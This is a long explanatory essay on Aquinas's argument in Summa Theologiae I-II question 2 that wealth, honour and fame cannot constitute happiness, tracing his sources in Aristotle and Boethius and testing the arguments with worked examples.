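# Aquinas's argument that wealth, honour, fame, power and pleasure cannot constitute happiness

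## The question Aquinas asks, and the answers he inherited

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris, Naples and other cities. His best-known work, the *Summa Theologiae*, is an unfinished theology textbook in three parts. The second part is about how human beings act, and it opens with five questions on happiness, which he wrote in Paris around 1271. In question 2 he considers the things people most often expect to make them happy, including wealth, honour, fame, power and pleasure. He argues in turn that each of them cannot, and concludes that only God can.

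Aquinas starts his book about human action with happiness. He explains in the prologue that the goal is the rule for whatever leads to it, so he has to settle the goal before he can say which actions bring a person closer to it and which lead away. Joseph Stenberg (2016) lays out the sequence of the five questions in his doctoral dissertation, *Aquinas on Happiness*. Question 1 is about the goal of human life in general, and question 2 is about the thing that could make a person happy. Question 3 is about what having that thing amounts to. Question 4 covers what else a happy person needs, and question 5 covers how a person attains happiness. Each question has eight articles.

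The eight articles of question 2 follow a rising order. Aquinas begins with what lies outside a person (wealth, honour, fame, power), then considers the body and its health, pleasure, goods of the soul, and finally anything God has created.

### How to read an article

An article is a single yes-or-no question that Aquinas works through in a fixed order, which he took from the formal debates of the medieval university. In article 1 the question is whether happiness consists in wealth. Aquinas first gives three objections in favour of wealth, under the formula "It would seem that". He then cites an authority against them in a short passage that begins "On the contrary". He gives his own view and his reasons for it only from the words "I answer that", and he closes with a reply to each objection.

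A reader who opens the book at random can therefore land on a claim that Aquinas is about to reject. The first objection in article 1 is that happiness lies in wealth because, according to Ecclesiastes, all things obey money. The first objection in article 4 is that happiness lies in power because power makes rulers resemble God. Quoting either conclusion as Aquinas's opinion would misrepresent him.

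Aquinas builds the objections out of texts he respects, and he often accepts most of an objection and rejects one step. The second objection in article 1 is that happiness lies in wealth, because happiness is a state in which all good things come together and money can get a person everything. Aquinas accepts the first premise, a definition by the Roman philosopher Boethius, but denies the second because some goods cannot be bought.

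The "On the contrary" passages also need care, because they favour the side Aquinas will take but often for a different reason from the one he later relies on. In question 2 they are mostly useful as a record of his reading. He quotes Boethius against wealth, fame, power and pleasure, and Aristotle, whom he calls "the Philosopher", against honour. For the last two articles, on the soul and on created goods, he turns to Augustine. Only the passage in the article on bodily goods names no authority. There Aquinas points out that elephants outlive us, lions are stronger and stags are faster.

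### Happiness, the last end, and having it

Aquinas's Latin word is *beatitudo*. The older English version of the *Summa Theologiae* translates it as "happiness", while Alfred Freddoso uses "beatitude" in his translation of question 2, *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*. According to Stenberg, Aquinas nearly always keeps a second word, *felicitas*, for the happiness of this life. Stenberg defends "happiness" as the translation of *beatitudo* because "blessedness" would suggest a purely religious ideal, or something that simply befalls a person, and Aquinas means neither. Aquinas uses *beatitudo* for the attainment of the last end, as he says in the prologue to question 2, and not for a mood such as cheerfulness.

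For Aquinas, an end is a goal. Most goals serve further goals. A student studies to pass an examination, wants to pass in order to get a post, and wants the post for the salary. A person's last end is the goal for the sake of which she wants everything else, and she does not want it for the sake of anything further. Aquinas argues that the chain has to stop somewhere, since a person who wanted each thing only for the sake of another would never start wanting anything. He also holds that nobody can have two last ends at once, which philosophers still dispute. A person need not think about her last end all the time, just as a traveller, he remarks, does not think of the destination at every step.

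Aquinas asks whether all people have the same last end, and answers that in one sense they do and in another they don't. Everyone wants to be fulfilled, but people disagree about where fulfilment lies. Some look for it in riches, some in pleasure, some elsewhere. He compares this with taste. Everybody likes sweet things, but one person likes the sweetness of wine best and another that of honey, and the best sweet thing is the one that pleases the person with the best palate. The comparison commits Aquinas to the view that people can be wrong about their own last end, as the miser and the glutton are when they look for fulfilment in the wrong place. This view matters for the rest of his argument.

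Aquinas then separates the thing a person seeks from its attainment. In one sense the miser's end is money, and in another it is possessing the money. Happiness has the same two sides. Question 2 is about what could make a person happy if she attained it, and Question 3 is about the attainment. The word "happiness" properly refers to the attainment, which is something in the person, though the thing that makes her happy may be outside her. Aquinas needs this distinction to agree with Boethius, who had written that God is happiness itself, without saying that a happy human being becomes God. He says that God is the thing to be attained, and that human happiness, the attainment of God, is something created that exists in human beings.

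He also distinguishes perfect from imperfect happiness. Perfect happiness is the direct vision of God, which he places after death. He gives two reasons why nobody can have it in this life. First, this life contains evils that no one escapes, such as ignorance, disordered desire and bodily suffering, and its goods pass away, though we naturally want to keep them. Second, no human being can see God's essence in this life. Imperfect happiness is a partial likeness of perfect happiness, which people can reach by their own powers when they think about what is true and act well. It can be lost, as when illness destroys a scholar's knowledge or a good man slides into vice.

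Aquinas thought an imperfect happiness was possible in this life, whereas Augustine, as Stenberg points out, thought everyone in this life was bound to be miserable. But Aquinas makes the distinction between perfect and imperfect happiness explicit only in question 3. In question 2 he hints at it, for instance when he mentions in passing happiness "inchoate or perfect", but otherwise writes as if there were one kind. This can mislead readers, because when he says that happiness cannot consist in wealth or honour, he is holding them to the standard of perfect happiness.

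### What a candidate has to do

Aquinas never sets that standard out as a list, but three requirements come back again and again in question 2.

If something constitutes happiness, people must want it for its own sake. This follows from the definition of a last end, and it rules out any good that is valuable only as a means to something else.

Whatever constitutes happiness must also be complete. Aquinas takes this requirement from Aristotle, who said that happiness is sufficient by itself, meaning that someone who has it lacks no good that a human being needs. So if a person could have something in full and still lack wisdom or health, that thing does not constitute happiness.

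Aquinas says in article 8 that happiness must also satisfy desire completely, because it would not be the last end if anything were left to want.

The second requirement, completeness, concerns the good a person has, while the third, rest, concerns his desire. Aquinas often does not separate them, but a man might lack something he needs and be too ignorant to miss it. His desire would then be at rest, in a way, even though his good was incomplete. Aquinas deals with this sort of case at the very end of the five questions, where he considers an old definition of the happy person as one who has everything he desires. He accepts the definition if "desires" means what human nature is made to want, but not if it means whatever a person has come to think worth having, because getting some of those things stands in the way of what he wants by nature. Merely being satisfied is therefore not enough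 to meet the third requirement.

Scholars disagree about which of these ideas comes first. Stenberg finds three definitions of perfect happiness in Aquinas: the final perfection of a rational nature, the attainment of the last end, and the possession of all one desires. Stenberg argues that Aquinas's reasoning starts from a plainer notion, that happiness is the complete good for a human being, even though the text begins with the last end. Aquinas then works out what such a good would have to be. On that reading, the requirements follow from what everyone already means by a perfectly good life. The obvious objection is to the first step, because someone who doubts that human beings want a complete good, rather than a succession of incomplete ones, will not feel bound by the standard.

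Aquinas does not rely only on the three requirements in question 2. Pleasure largely meets the first, since nobody needs a further reason to want it, so he rejects it on other grounds. Honour fails partly because it is a sign of an excellence the person already has, and power fails partly because it is a starting point for action, whereas happiness is the end.

The goods that Aquinas rejects as the last end can still be good and worth considerable effort. J. Budziszewski's *Commentary on Thomas Aquinas's Treatise on Happiness and Ultimate Purpose* heads question 2 "Failed Candidates", which is fair if we remember that they fail as candidates for the complete good of a human life. Aquinas says that using power well in ruling many people is a very good thing. He also says that it is reasonable to prefer health to riches, which suggests that he sees some value in both. And he thinks that the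 imperfect happiness of this life depends on several of these goods, including some property and reasonable health.

### Aristotle's three lives

Aquinas based his list partly on earlier answers. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle observes that nearly everybody uses the word *eudaimonia* for the highest good that action can achieve, but that people disagree about what it is. The same man will even change his answer, naming health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. In chapter 5, Aristotle sorts the answers by looking at how people live, and picks out three kinds of life.

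Most people take the good to be pleasure and choose the life of enjoyment. Aristotle calls this life slavish and fit for cattle, and says it is taken seriously only because many powerful men share the tastes of Sardanapalus, an Assyrian king legendary for his luxury. This is a weak argument, and Aristotle's fuller discussion of pleasure comes in later books.

Aristotle says that more refined and active people choose public life and take the good to be honour. He argues against this view because honour depends more on those who give it than on the one who receives it, while we sense that the good is a person's own and hard to take away. People also seem to want honour in order to be sure of their own worth, since they want it from sensible judges who know them, and for their virtue. If so, virtue is better than honour by their own standard. Aristotle thinks that even virtue falls short as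 the end of public life, because a person can have it while asleep, while doing nothing all his life, or while suffering the worst misfortunes, and nobody would call such a person happy except to defend a theory.

The third life is the life of contemplation, in which a person considers truth for its own sake. Aristotle only names it in chapter 5 and promises to come back to it, which he does in the tenth book, where he ranks it highest.

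Aristotle discusses the life of money-making only briefly and does not count it among the three lives. He says that people take it up under a kind of compulsion, and that wealth is plainly not the good we are looking for, since it is useful, and useful things are sought for the sake of something else.

Aquinas adopted much of this. Article 2 repeats both points about honour, and article 1 develops the remark about wealth. The requirement that happiness be complete and sufficient comes from chapter 7 of the same book. But Aristotle was comparing whole ways of life and did not treat power or fame separately, so Aquinas drew on Boethius for those.

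### Boethius's five goods

Boethius was a Roman aristocrat who rose to high office under Theodoric, the Gothic king of Italy, and saw both his sons become consuls in the same year. Theodoric then had him arrested for treason and executed around 524. Boethius wrote the *Consolation of Philosophy* while awaiting execution, so he had experienced most of the goods he discusses and knew how quickly they could be lost. The book is a conversation between the prisoner and Philosophy, who comes to his cell as a woman.

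In the third book of Boethius's *Consolation of Philosophy*, Lady Philosophy defines happiness as a good that leaves a person nothing more to desire once he has it. It must contain every good, because if any were missing there would still be something to wish for. She says that all people want happiness by nature but seek it in different ways, of which she lists five: wealth, position, power, fame and pleasure. She does not list bodily advantages separately, since people value strength for the might it gives them, beauty and speed for renown, and health for pleasure. She adds that many people mix these aims, wanting riches for the sake of power, for example, or power for the sake of money.

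She pairs each pursuit with what people hope to get from it. The pairs below, and her complaint about each, follow the chapter summaries in Standard Ebooks' *True Happiness and False*, the third book in H. R. James's translation.

| What people pursue | What they hope it will bring | Philosophy's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Contentment, a life without wants | Riches add to a person's wants |
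| High position | Reverence | Titles mean nothing in distant lands, and time wears them out |
| Sovereignty | Power | It cannot keep even the ruler safe, and tyrants live in fear |
| Fame | Renown | For those who do not deserve it, fame is a disgrace |
| Pleasure | Gladness of heart | It begins in restless desire and ends in regret |

Some of the complaints in the right-hand column are generalisations about how things usually go, and a lucky man might be an exception. If Philosophy had offered only these, she would have shown that the five roads are risky, which is less than she claims.

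In chapter 9 of the third book she explains why the roads fail. Contentment, power, reverence, renown and joy are all truly good, but they are by nature one thing, and people go wrong by pursuing a part of it separately. She argues roughly that someone who truly lacked nothing could not be weak, because a weak person needs the protection of others. A being that lacked nothing and had all power would deserve reverence and renown, and would surely be glad. So whoever had one of the five completely would have them all. A man who pursues money alone gives up influence, lives in obscurity and denies himself pleasures in order to save. He ends up powerless and open to injury, without even the security he wanted the money for.

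Philosophy then turns to God. Nothing better than God can be conceived, so God's goodness is perfect. Perfect good is happiness, so true happiness is in God, and people become happy by sharing in what God is. The argument depends on the claim that the five goods are really one, and a sceptic can ask why a being that lacked nothing would have to be famous.

Aquinas's candidates up to article 6 are the five he took from Boethius, plus the body. He reverses the order of power and fame, and replaces high office with honour, the respect that others show. He also keeps Boethius's definition of happiness as the sum of all goods, but adjusts it. In question 3 he argues that perfect happiness contains all goods because it joins a person to the source of all goods, so she doesn't need to collect each one separately, money included. He accepts that the imperfect happiness of this life does require a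 collection of goods, enough to live and act well. He also thinks the definition describes happiness only in general. For what happiness is in itself, he prefers Aristotle's view that it is an activity.

In question 2, Aquinas judges each good by what it is and does not adopt the argument of chapter 9. He never says there that wealth fails because the wealthy man has cut it off from reverence and joy.

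### The earlier elimination

Aquinas had already gone through the list before he wrote the articles of 1271, in the third book of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, which a Columbia University reading text, *The Summa Against the Gentiles*, dates to 1259–1264. He first argues for his conclusion directly there, in chapter 25 of *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*. He reasons that each thing has its end in its own proper activity, that the proper activity of a being with an intellect is to understand, and that this activity is best when its object is best. He concludes that the end of every being with an intellect is to understand God.

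He turns to the rivals only after this. Chapter 27 is on bodily pleasure, and the next four chapters cover honours, glory, riches and worldly power in turn. He then rejects the goods of the body, the life of the senses, the acts of the moral virtues, prudence, and finally art, by which he means skill in making things. In chapter 37, which is online as INTERS's *The Ultimate Felicity of Man Consists in the Contemplation of God*, he concludes that only the contemplation of truth is left. In support, he adds that no other animal shares in that activity and that people do not pursue it for the sake of anything else. At the end of the chapter, in INTERS's text, he describes this elimination as an induction that makes clear by another route what he had already proved by argument.

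Unlike the later articles, these chapters also have no objections or replies. Aquinas gives a series of short arguments, each meant to stand alone. Chapter 30, in the online text *Contra Gentiles* (2021), begins with two. The first is that we want riches only for the sake of something else. The second is that riches benefit us chiefly when we spend them, whereas the highest good cannot be something that benefits us by our parting with it. Chapter 27, which Catholic Answers posted as Aquinas's *Human Happiness* (2019), begins with the claim that pleasure exists for the sake of activity. Bodily pleasure goes with activities that have obvious further purposes, such as eating to stay alive and sex to produce children, so the pleasure cannot be the last end either.

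When Aquinas came back to the subject in the *Summa Theologiae*, he moved pleasure from first place to sixth, behind wealth, honour, fame, power and the body. The articles rise from outer goods to inner ones, an order he had already used in the summary in chapter 37 but not in the chapters it summarised. He also considered a broader range of pleasures. The earlier chapter is about the pleasures of the flesh, above all food and sex, while in article 6 he asks about delight of every kind, even the delight that a person would take in the perfect good.

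A larger change comes from the distinction between the thing sought and its attainment. In the earlier work, Aquinas considers riches and honours alongside acts of virtue and works of skill, so he compares things a person might have with things a person might do, and he concludes that happiness is an activity, contemplation. In the later work, he considers things first, in question 2, and concludes that happiness is found in God. He leaves the comparison of activities, of sensing with thinking and of practical with contemplative thought, to question 3.

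In article 8 Aquinas also added an argument against every created good at once, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He needed it because a critic of a proof by elimination can always suggest a candidate that the author forgot. This was less of a problem in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where chapter 25 had already made the case for God independently. Question 2 follows only a brief statement in question 1 that human beings reach their last end by knowing and loving God. Gaps in the list do not matter if the argument in article 8 works. Without it, the separate articles may still show that wealth or honour cannot be the last end, but they no longer lead to God.

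## The argument against wealth

Aquinas considers wealth first, probably because so many people identify it with happiness, as J. Budziszewski suggests in his *Commentary on Thomas Aquinas's Treatise on Happiness and Ultimate Purpose*. In a short argument, Aquinas divides wealth into two kinds and asks what people want each kind for.

In article 1, Aquinas distinguishes natural wealth from artificial wealth. Natural wealth consists of things that meet bodily needs, such as food, drink, clothing, carts and houses. Artificial wealth is money. It does not itself feed or shelter anyone, and people invented it to make exchange easier and to measure prices.

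1. Nobody wants the last end for the sake of anything further.
2. All wealth is either natural wealth or money.
3. People want natural wealth in order to sustain human life.
4. So natural wealth is not the last end (from 1 and 3).
5. People want money only in order to get natural wealth.
6. So money is not the last end either (from 1 and 5).
7. Only the last end can constitute happiness, so wealth cannot (from 2, 4 and 6).

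Aquinas adds that money is even less fit to be the last end than food or shelter, because it is a means of getting them. A labourer wants coins to buy bread, and bread to stay alive. Mary Hirschfeld, in *Reflection on the Financial Crisis* (2015), calls money "an instrumental good to an instrumental good".

The argument is valid. The first premise is part of what "last end" means. Aquinas supports the third by claiming that food, clothes and houses rank below human beings in the order of nature and exist for their sake. It would be odd to suppose that people exist for the sake of their houses.

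Premise 5 is too narrow, because money buys more than the necessities of life. In a later discussion of covetousness in *The Summa Theologica* (1947), Aquinas says that money can also get a person pleasures and honours, which people want for reasons other than their usefulness. We can repair the premise by saying that people want money only for what it buys. On that version, money still cannot be the last end, but a rich man might reply that his last end is the pleasure he buys with it. Aquinas does not answer this reply until article 6.

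### Aristotle's householders and traders

Aquinas took the division between natural and artificial wealth from a discussion of household management in the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*. In chapter 8 (reproduced online by Classical Wisdom), Aristotle defines riches as a stock of instruments for use in a household or a state. No craft needs an unlimited number of tools, so there is a limit to the riches a household needs, although the Athenian poet and statesman Solon had written that there was none. In his *Commentary on Aristotle's Politics*, which *A Source Book on Early Monetary Thought* (2020) dates to about 1272, Aquinas gives the example of a smith, who does not need endless hammers or one hammer of infinite size.

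In chapter 9 of the *Politics*, Aristotle describes how money arose. People at first bartered what they had too much of for what they lacked. When they began to trade with other countries, they needed something easier to carry, so they agreed on metals such as iron and silver, which they first weighed and later stamped. Once coins existed, some people began to trade just to get more of them. Aristotle reports the opinion that money is a sham, because it becomes worthless if its users switch to something else, and because a man can have a great deal of it and still starve, as Midas did in the fable when his food turned to gold. He thinks people are right to look for a better notion of riches than a quantity of coin.

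Aristotle also explains why a trader never has enough money. Someone practising an art seeks its end without limit, but uses the means only as far as the end requires. A doctor, for example, tries to make his patient as healthy as possible, but gives only as much medicine as that takes. Money is the trader's end, so he has no reason to stop at any particular sum, while the householder wants it only as a means. Aristotle admits that householders accumulate money too. He thinks this is partly because they confuse their aim with the trader's, since both use money, and partly because they are intent on living rather than on living well. Aquinas expands on the second point in his commentary. He says that people would be content with enough to meet their natural needs if they tried to live virtuously, but most want to live as they please, and what pleases them has no limit.

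Aristotle's contrast is therefore largely between two ways of using the same money. In article 1 Aquinas instead sorts wealth by the kind of thing it is, separating bread from coins. This makes his argument tidier but causes trouble when he discusses unlimited desire.

### Desire without limit

Aquinas's third objection in article 1 is that money might seem to be the highest good. Our desire for the highest good never gives out, so it seems to be infinite. The desire for riches fits that description better than any other, since according to Ecclesiastes a covetous man never has his fill of money.

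Aquinas first replies that the desire for natural wealth is not infinite, because a certain amount is enough for nature. The desire for money is infinite, he says, because it serves disordered desire, which has no measure.

He then argues that the desires for money and for the highest good are both endless, but in opposite ways. The more fully a person has the highest good, the better she knows it, so she loves it more and thinks less of everything else. Aquinas finds this desire in Ecclesiasticus, where Wisdom says that those who eat her will still be hungry. Once people have riches, or any other good that passes away, they learn that it is not enough, begin to despise it, and want something else. He finds this desire in John's gospel, where Jesus tells a woman at a well that whoever drinks its water will be thirsty again. Aquinas therefore takes the miser's endless craving, which the objector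 had offered as evidence that happiness consists in money, as evidence that it does not.

In question 30 of the same part of *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas explains where such craving comes from. The question is about *concupiscentia*, the craving for what is pleasant, which Freddoso translates as "sentient desire" in *Concupiscence*. We share some cravings, such as those for food and drink, with other animals. These are finite at any one time, because nature needs only a definite amount. They are endless only in that they return, as hunger does the day after a meal. Only human beings have the other cravings, because they can think of something as good beyond what nature requires. These cravings follow reason, which can always go further, just as it can always add to a number. Someone who wants riches can therefore want simply to be as rich as possible.

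Aquinas adds a second reason, from Aristotle's remarks on ends and means. People who make riches their end want them without limit, but people who want riches for the necessities of life want only as much as those necessities require. This distinction seems more accurate than the reply in article 1, where Aquinas writes as if every desire for coins were unlimited. It also gives him a better answer to the objector. People want without limit whatever they treat as an end, so the miser's boundless desire shows that he treats money as his end, but not whether he is right to do so.

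Aquinas's claim about disappointment is less secure. It is a generalisation about how people react when they get what they wanted, and later research bears on whether their wants are unlimited. He also assumes that people tire of their possessions because they have come to know them better, when they may just have got used to them. If so, they could tire of any good, including the highest. Aquinas needs another reason to treat the highest good as an exception, and he does not give one until article 8.

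### A household and its savings

Suppose a family needs €2,400 a month for rent, food, heating, electricity, clothes, transport, medicines and school costs. It earns €2,800 a month and saves the remaining €400 until it has a reserve of €14,400, enough for six months' expenses. This takes three years, and then it can stop saving. Over forty years the same needs will cost €1,152,000, but the family never wants all of that money at once. Its desire is endless only in that, like hunger, it keeps returning after it has been satisfied. If the rent rises by €200 a month, the reserve has to rise to €15,600, but only because the family needs more.

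Suppose a family always wants double what it has. With €20,000 in the bank, it wants €40,000 and is €20,000 short. When it reaches €40,000, it wants €80,000 and is €40,000 short. Each time it reaches its target, the next one is further away. No sum could end this, because any sum can be doubled.

The first family has a purpose that sets how much is enough. Hirschfeld gives the example of medicine. If two pills a day control a patient's blood pressure, she wants two, not five or six. A review of Hirschfeld's work from the Independent Institute points out that economists who assume more is always better in effect define people as insatiable. Hirschfeld thinks this assumption makes scarcity look permanent, because people who want goods without limit but can produce only so many will never have enough, however rich they become.

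But people can also want natural wealth without limit. Hirschfeld describes a buyer who gets a more expensive couch when his income rises. The couch spoils the look of the living room, and he finds he needs more money for a matching coffee table and carpets. He wants furniture rather than coins, but he may never have enough. Whether desire has a limit depends on whether a person lets a purpose limit it. This is closer to Aristotle's distinction between uses than to article 1's division between natural wealth, such as bread, and artificial wealth, such as coins.

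The limit can also shift. Aquinas allows people to seek as much as they need to live in keeping with their condition of life, not just enough to survive, and Hirschfeld points out that he leaves room for generosity and for spending on a grand scale in a good cause. A family that moves to a richer street can easily convince itself that its condition of life now requires a larger car. Aquinas's allowance is humane, but it makes the limit harder to find.

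### Misers, savers and people who want a choice

Even in its repaired form, premise 5 looks false as a description of what people want. A miser goes without things to keep his money, so he does not want it for what it buys. Aquinas himself uses the miser in question 1 as an example of someone whose end is money. John Stuart Mill later used the love of money to show how people can come to want a means for its own sake.

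We could defend the premise by looking for a further purpose. Perhaps the miser enjoys thinking of himself as rich and wants the money for that pleasure. Budziszewski lists several motives that go with the desire for riches, including fear of not having enough, the wish for status and the love of power. These probably explain much hoarding. But if we insist that every miser must have some such motive, whatever he says, nothing could count against the premise, and it is no longer a claim about how people behave.

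Aquinas's argument more easily accounts for people who hold money for security. The family with €14,400 in the bank benefits every day without spending any of it, because they have less to fear from an illness or a lost job. This fits poorly with the remark Aquinas quotes from Boethius in the "On the contrary" passage of article 1, that wealth shines more when people give it away than when they hoard it. But the main argument still holds, because the family wants the reserve for what it would buy if things went wrong and for the peace of mind this brings.

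The second objection in article 1 cites Aristotle's remark that people invented money as a kind of guarantee of obtaining whatever they want. Aquinas replies that money can buy only what is for sale, and he cites Proverbs on the fool who cannot buy wisdom. In his commentary on the *Politics*, he also mentions that a king or a community can decide that coins have no value, in which case they no longer guarantee anything.

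People may also go on saving for a more innocent reason, which is security. One can always imagine a longer illness or a worse war, so a reserve against every possible misfortune would have no upper limit. An anxious person might keep adding to her savings without being greedy or thinking that money is the highest good. Aquinas attributes the unlimited desire for money to disordered desire, which seems harsh in her case. He could fairly reply, though, that money cannot give her the security she wants, because no sum removes every danger.

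Freedom of choice fits premise 5 less well. A woman might save enough to be able to leave her job, and then stay in it for the rest of her career. She doesn't plan to buy anything with the money, even in an emergency. She values being free to leave, which is not a good that she buys. Still, she wants the money for the sake of her independence, so we should loosen the premise again and say that people want money only for what it makes possible. The argument then covers both her and the anxious saver. One could then ask whether having choices might itself be the last end, which is close to the question Aquinas asks about power in article 4.

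### How people want money, and how they should

The miser is still a counterexample if premise 5 describes how people actually want things. Aquinas does write it as a description, saying that people do not seek artificial wealth except for the sake of natural wealth. But he can hardly mean that nobody does otherwise, given what he says about misers and traders. He is more likely saying what money is for and how a person ought to want it. His remarks that possessions rank below people in the order of nature and that the unlimited desire for money is disordered support this reading. On this reading, the miser does not refute the premise, because he is mistaken in valuing money for its own sake.

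This reading rescues the argument, but Aquinas can no longer appeal to something the miser would have to admit about his own desires. He has to claim that some things are worth wanting for themselves and others are not, whatever people want. Someone who believes that things have value because people want them will reject this claim, and Aquinas does not argue for it in the body of article 1.

The story of Midas helps the argument more than the fact that people invented money for exchange, since people often find new uses for old inventions. Suppose a miser learns that nobody will ever accept his coins again. If he loses interest in them, he wanted what they could do rather than the coins themselves. If he wants them as much as ever, he values them as metal discs, and few people would believe that a chest of metal discs is the complete good of a human life. The miser might believe it, though,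 and then we need some reason to trust our judgement over his.

### The healthy palate

The first objector argues that happiness must lie in whatever has the greatest hold on people's affections, and quotes the verse that all things obey money as evidence that this is wealth. Aquinas replies that all bodily things obey money in the eyes of the foolish majority, who know only the bodily goods that money can buy. We should rely on the wise to judge human goods, he says, just as we rely on people with a sound sense of taste to judge flavours.

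Aquinas compared goods with flavours in question 1, and here he uses the comparison to explain why majority opinion does not settle whether happiness consists in wealth. If everyone in a house has a fever, they may all find honey bitter, but we would ask somebody healthy how it tastes rather than conclude that it had gone bad. In the same way, Aquinas thinks, the fact that many people want money very much is no evidence that happiness consists in it.

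The comparison is useful only if we can recognise the wise without already knowing which goods are best. This is possible with taste, because a doctor can diagnose a fever without asking the patient how honey tastes. If "wise" simply meant "not putting money first", Aquinas's argument would be circular. He hints at an independent test. The fools in his reply know only the goods that money can buy, so a competent judge would also have to know goods that it cannot buy, such as wisdom.

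That requirement is sensible, but it may not produce agreement. A scholar who knows the pleasures of understanding as well as anyone might still prefer to be rich. Aquinas would have to say that something else was wrong with her judgement, and he does not explain in article 1 what that could be. John Locke later took differences in taste to show that different things make different people happy, and on his view there need be nothing wrong with her judgement.

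## The argument against honour and fame

After wealth, Aquinas considers honour, which is the respect that others show a person, for instance by bowing to her or giving her a medal. Fame, or glory, is being well known and praised, which takes many admirers, while honour needs only one. Aquinas argues that neither can make anyone happy, because other people's good opinion is a response to some good that the person already has.

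### Honour as a sign

Aquinas argues in article 2 that people honour someone for some excellence in him, so honour is a sign of that excellence and a testimony to it. A person's excellence lies above all in happiness, the complete human good, and then in the goods that give him a share in it. Honour may therefore follow from happiness, but happiness cannot principally consist in honour. Similarly, a certificate of health is a sign of health but does not make anyone healthy.

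One objection in the article is that happiness must consist in honour, because honour belongs to God and to the most excellent beings. Aquinas uses this point to support his own case, replying that we owe them honour because they are already excellent, and that our honour does not make them so.

Aquinas's premise is more plausible as a claim about what honour means than as a claim about who gets it. People can receive honour without any excellence, as a stupid duke does when his courtiers bow to him. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition*, points out that honour in the old hierarchical societies depended on inequality, since some people could have it only if others did not. Public awards still work this way. The Order of Canada, he says, would be worthless if every adult Canadian got it tomorrow. But honour of this kind may mark a person out only for his birth or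 his office. Even so, a flatterer has to pretend that the duke is wise or brave, and the duke would take offence if the flatterer stopped.

The argument in article 2 also doesn't rule out the view that the best life includes both excellence and the honour it deserves. A sign of one good can be good in its own right, as a healthy complexion is a sign of health and also pleasant to look at. In *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, as in the Latin, Aquinas concludes only that happiness cannot lie "principally" in honour, which leaves room for honour as a lesser part of a happy life. He may not have meant much by the word, but his argument does not prove more than this.

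The "On the contrary" passage relies on a different point, Aristotle's remark that honour depends on the giver. Happiness is in the happy person, but honour is in the people who show it. When an audience stands up for a singer, for example, it is the audience that acts. However, if this were an argument about the thing that makes a person happy, it would also count against God, since God is not part of the person either. Aquinas would have to add that a person attains God through her own activity, whereas only other people can honour her.

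### Why people want honour from the wise

The third objection in article 2 is that people will accept any other loss to keep their honour, so honour must be what they want most. Aquinas agrees that people want honour very much, but he thinks this is because they naturally desire happiness, and honour follows from happiness. Like Aristotle, he thinks they want it above all from good judges, as evidence of their own worth. For example, a nod from a great pianist pleases a young one more than an hour of applause from her relatives, because it is better evidence that she plays well.

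The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel later told a story with a similar point, in which two people fight for recognition until one submits and becomes the other's slave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, the master does not get adequate recognition, because he does not regard a slave as a competent judge.

Aquinas's explanation does not fit everybody. An impostor may enjoy praise that he knows is false, so he can hardly be looking for evidence of his merits. To find out whom the explanation fits, we could ask people whether they would still want some praise after learning that it rested on a mistake. Those who would be embarrassed want honour for the reason Aquinas gives, but those who would still want the praise are more like the miser, and Aquinas could say only that they are mistaken about what honour is for.

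He also has to address Aristotle's view that happiness is the reward of virtue, since Aristotle says much the same of honour. Aquinas replies that virtuous people do not act for the sake of honour. They accept it in place of a reward, from people who have nothing greater to give, but their real reward is happiness. If they did act for honour, they would have ambition instead of virtue. He does not explain why, but presumably someone who works for honour will do whatever people admire, good or bad, and has no motive to do good when nobody is looking.

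A good person can still enjoy being honoured. A nurse can be glad of her patients' thanks as long as she would look after them just as well without them. But honour is an awkward choice of last end, because a man who does everything so that others will honour him for his virtue no longer has the virtue.

### Fame and the order of knowledge

In article 3 Aquinas defines glory as clear knowledge together with praise. He credits the definition to Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, although editors have traced it to Augustine.

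1. A famous person is one whom many people know about and praise.
2. Human knowledge is an effect of the thing known.
3. So if people know that a woman is happy, her happiness is a cause of their knowledge.
4. So their knowledge cannot be the cause of her happiness.
5. So her happiness cannot consist in fame.

The second premise is common sense in most cases. We know that it is snowing because it is snowing, and our knowledge does not make the snow fall.

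The last step needs more support, because someone can hold that happiness consists in fame without holding that fame causes happiness. But knowledge and praise have to be about something. If a woman's good consisted entirely in other people's knowing how good her life was, there would be nothing for them to know. Even celebrities who seem to be famous only for being famous have to be praised for something other than the admiration itself, such as their looks or their nerve.

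God's knowledge is an exception because it causes the things God knows. His knowledge of human beings is more like an architect's knowledge of a house, which exists before the house and guides the builders, than like a visitor's, which comes from looking at it. Aquinas therefore says that human happiness depends on the glory a person has with God. He uses this to answer an objection based on Paul's letter to the Romans, which promises the saints glory in return for their sufferings. But he calls God's knowledge the cause of happiness, without saying that happiness consists in it.

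He adds that fame is often false, because human knowledge is especially unreliable about particular actions. We can see a man give money to a hospital without knowing why he does it. An objector says that fame spreads a person's good to others. Aquinas replies that if what people believe about a man is true, their belief derives from a good he already had, and if it is false, he lacks the good they praise. He concludes that fame can in no way make a person happy.

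Another objector suggests that fame gives people a kind of eternity, since others may remember them long after they die. Aquinas replies that a false rumour can easily destroy fame, and that if fame lasts, it does so by accident, whereas happiness is stable by its nature. Showing that fame can be undeserved or lost would not be enough by itself, because a lucky person might have fame that was both deserved and lasting. Aquinas needs the argument about causes to show that even this person's happiness would not consist in fame.

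### Two doctors

Suppose Dr Marsh works out that a fever is coming from a town's well. She persuades the council to close it, and saves several hundred lives. The council gives her a medal, and newspapers make her famous across the country. In the next town, the same fever dies out when the weather changes. Dr Hale, who has been selling a useless tonic, claims the credit and gets the same medal and as much newspaper coverage.

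By the argument of article 2, Marsh's medal is a sign of skill and persistence that she had before she received it and would keep if the council took it back. Hale's medal is supposed to be a sign of the same qualities, but he does not have them, and the medal does not give them to him. By the argument of article 3, Marsh's work caused people to know about her, and her fame followed. People praise Hale because they falsely believe in a good that does not exist.

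Suppose that a rival spreads a false rumour that Marsh invented her figures. She may lose her fame within a week, while Hale may be lucky and keep his until he dies. Two equally famous people can therefore differ in the good that fame is supposed to reflect, and the one who deserves her fame can lose it without becoming a worse doctor.

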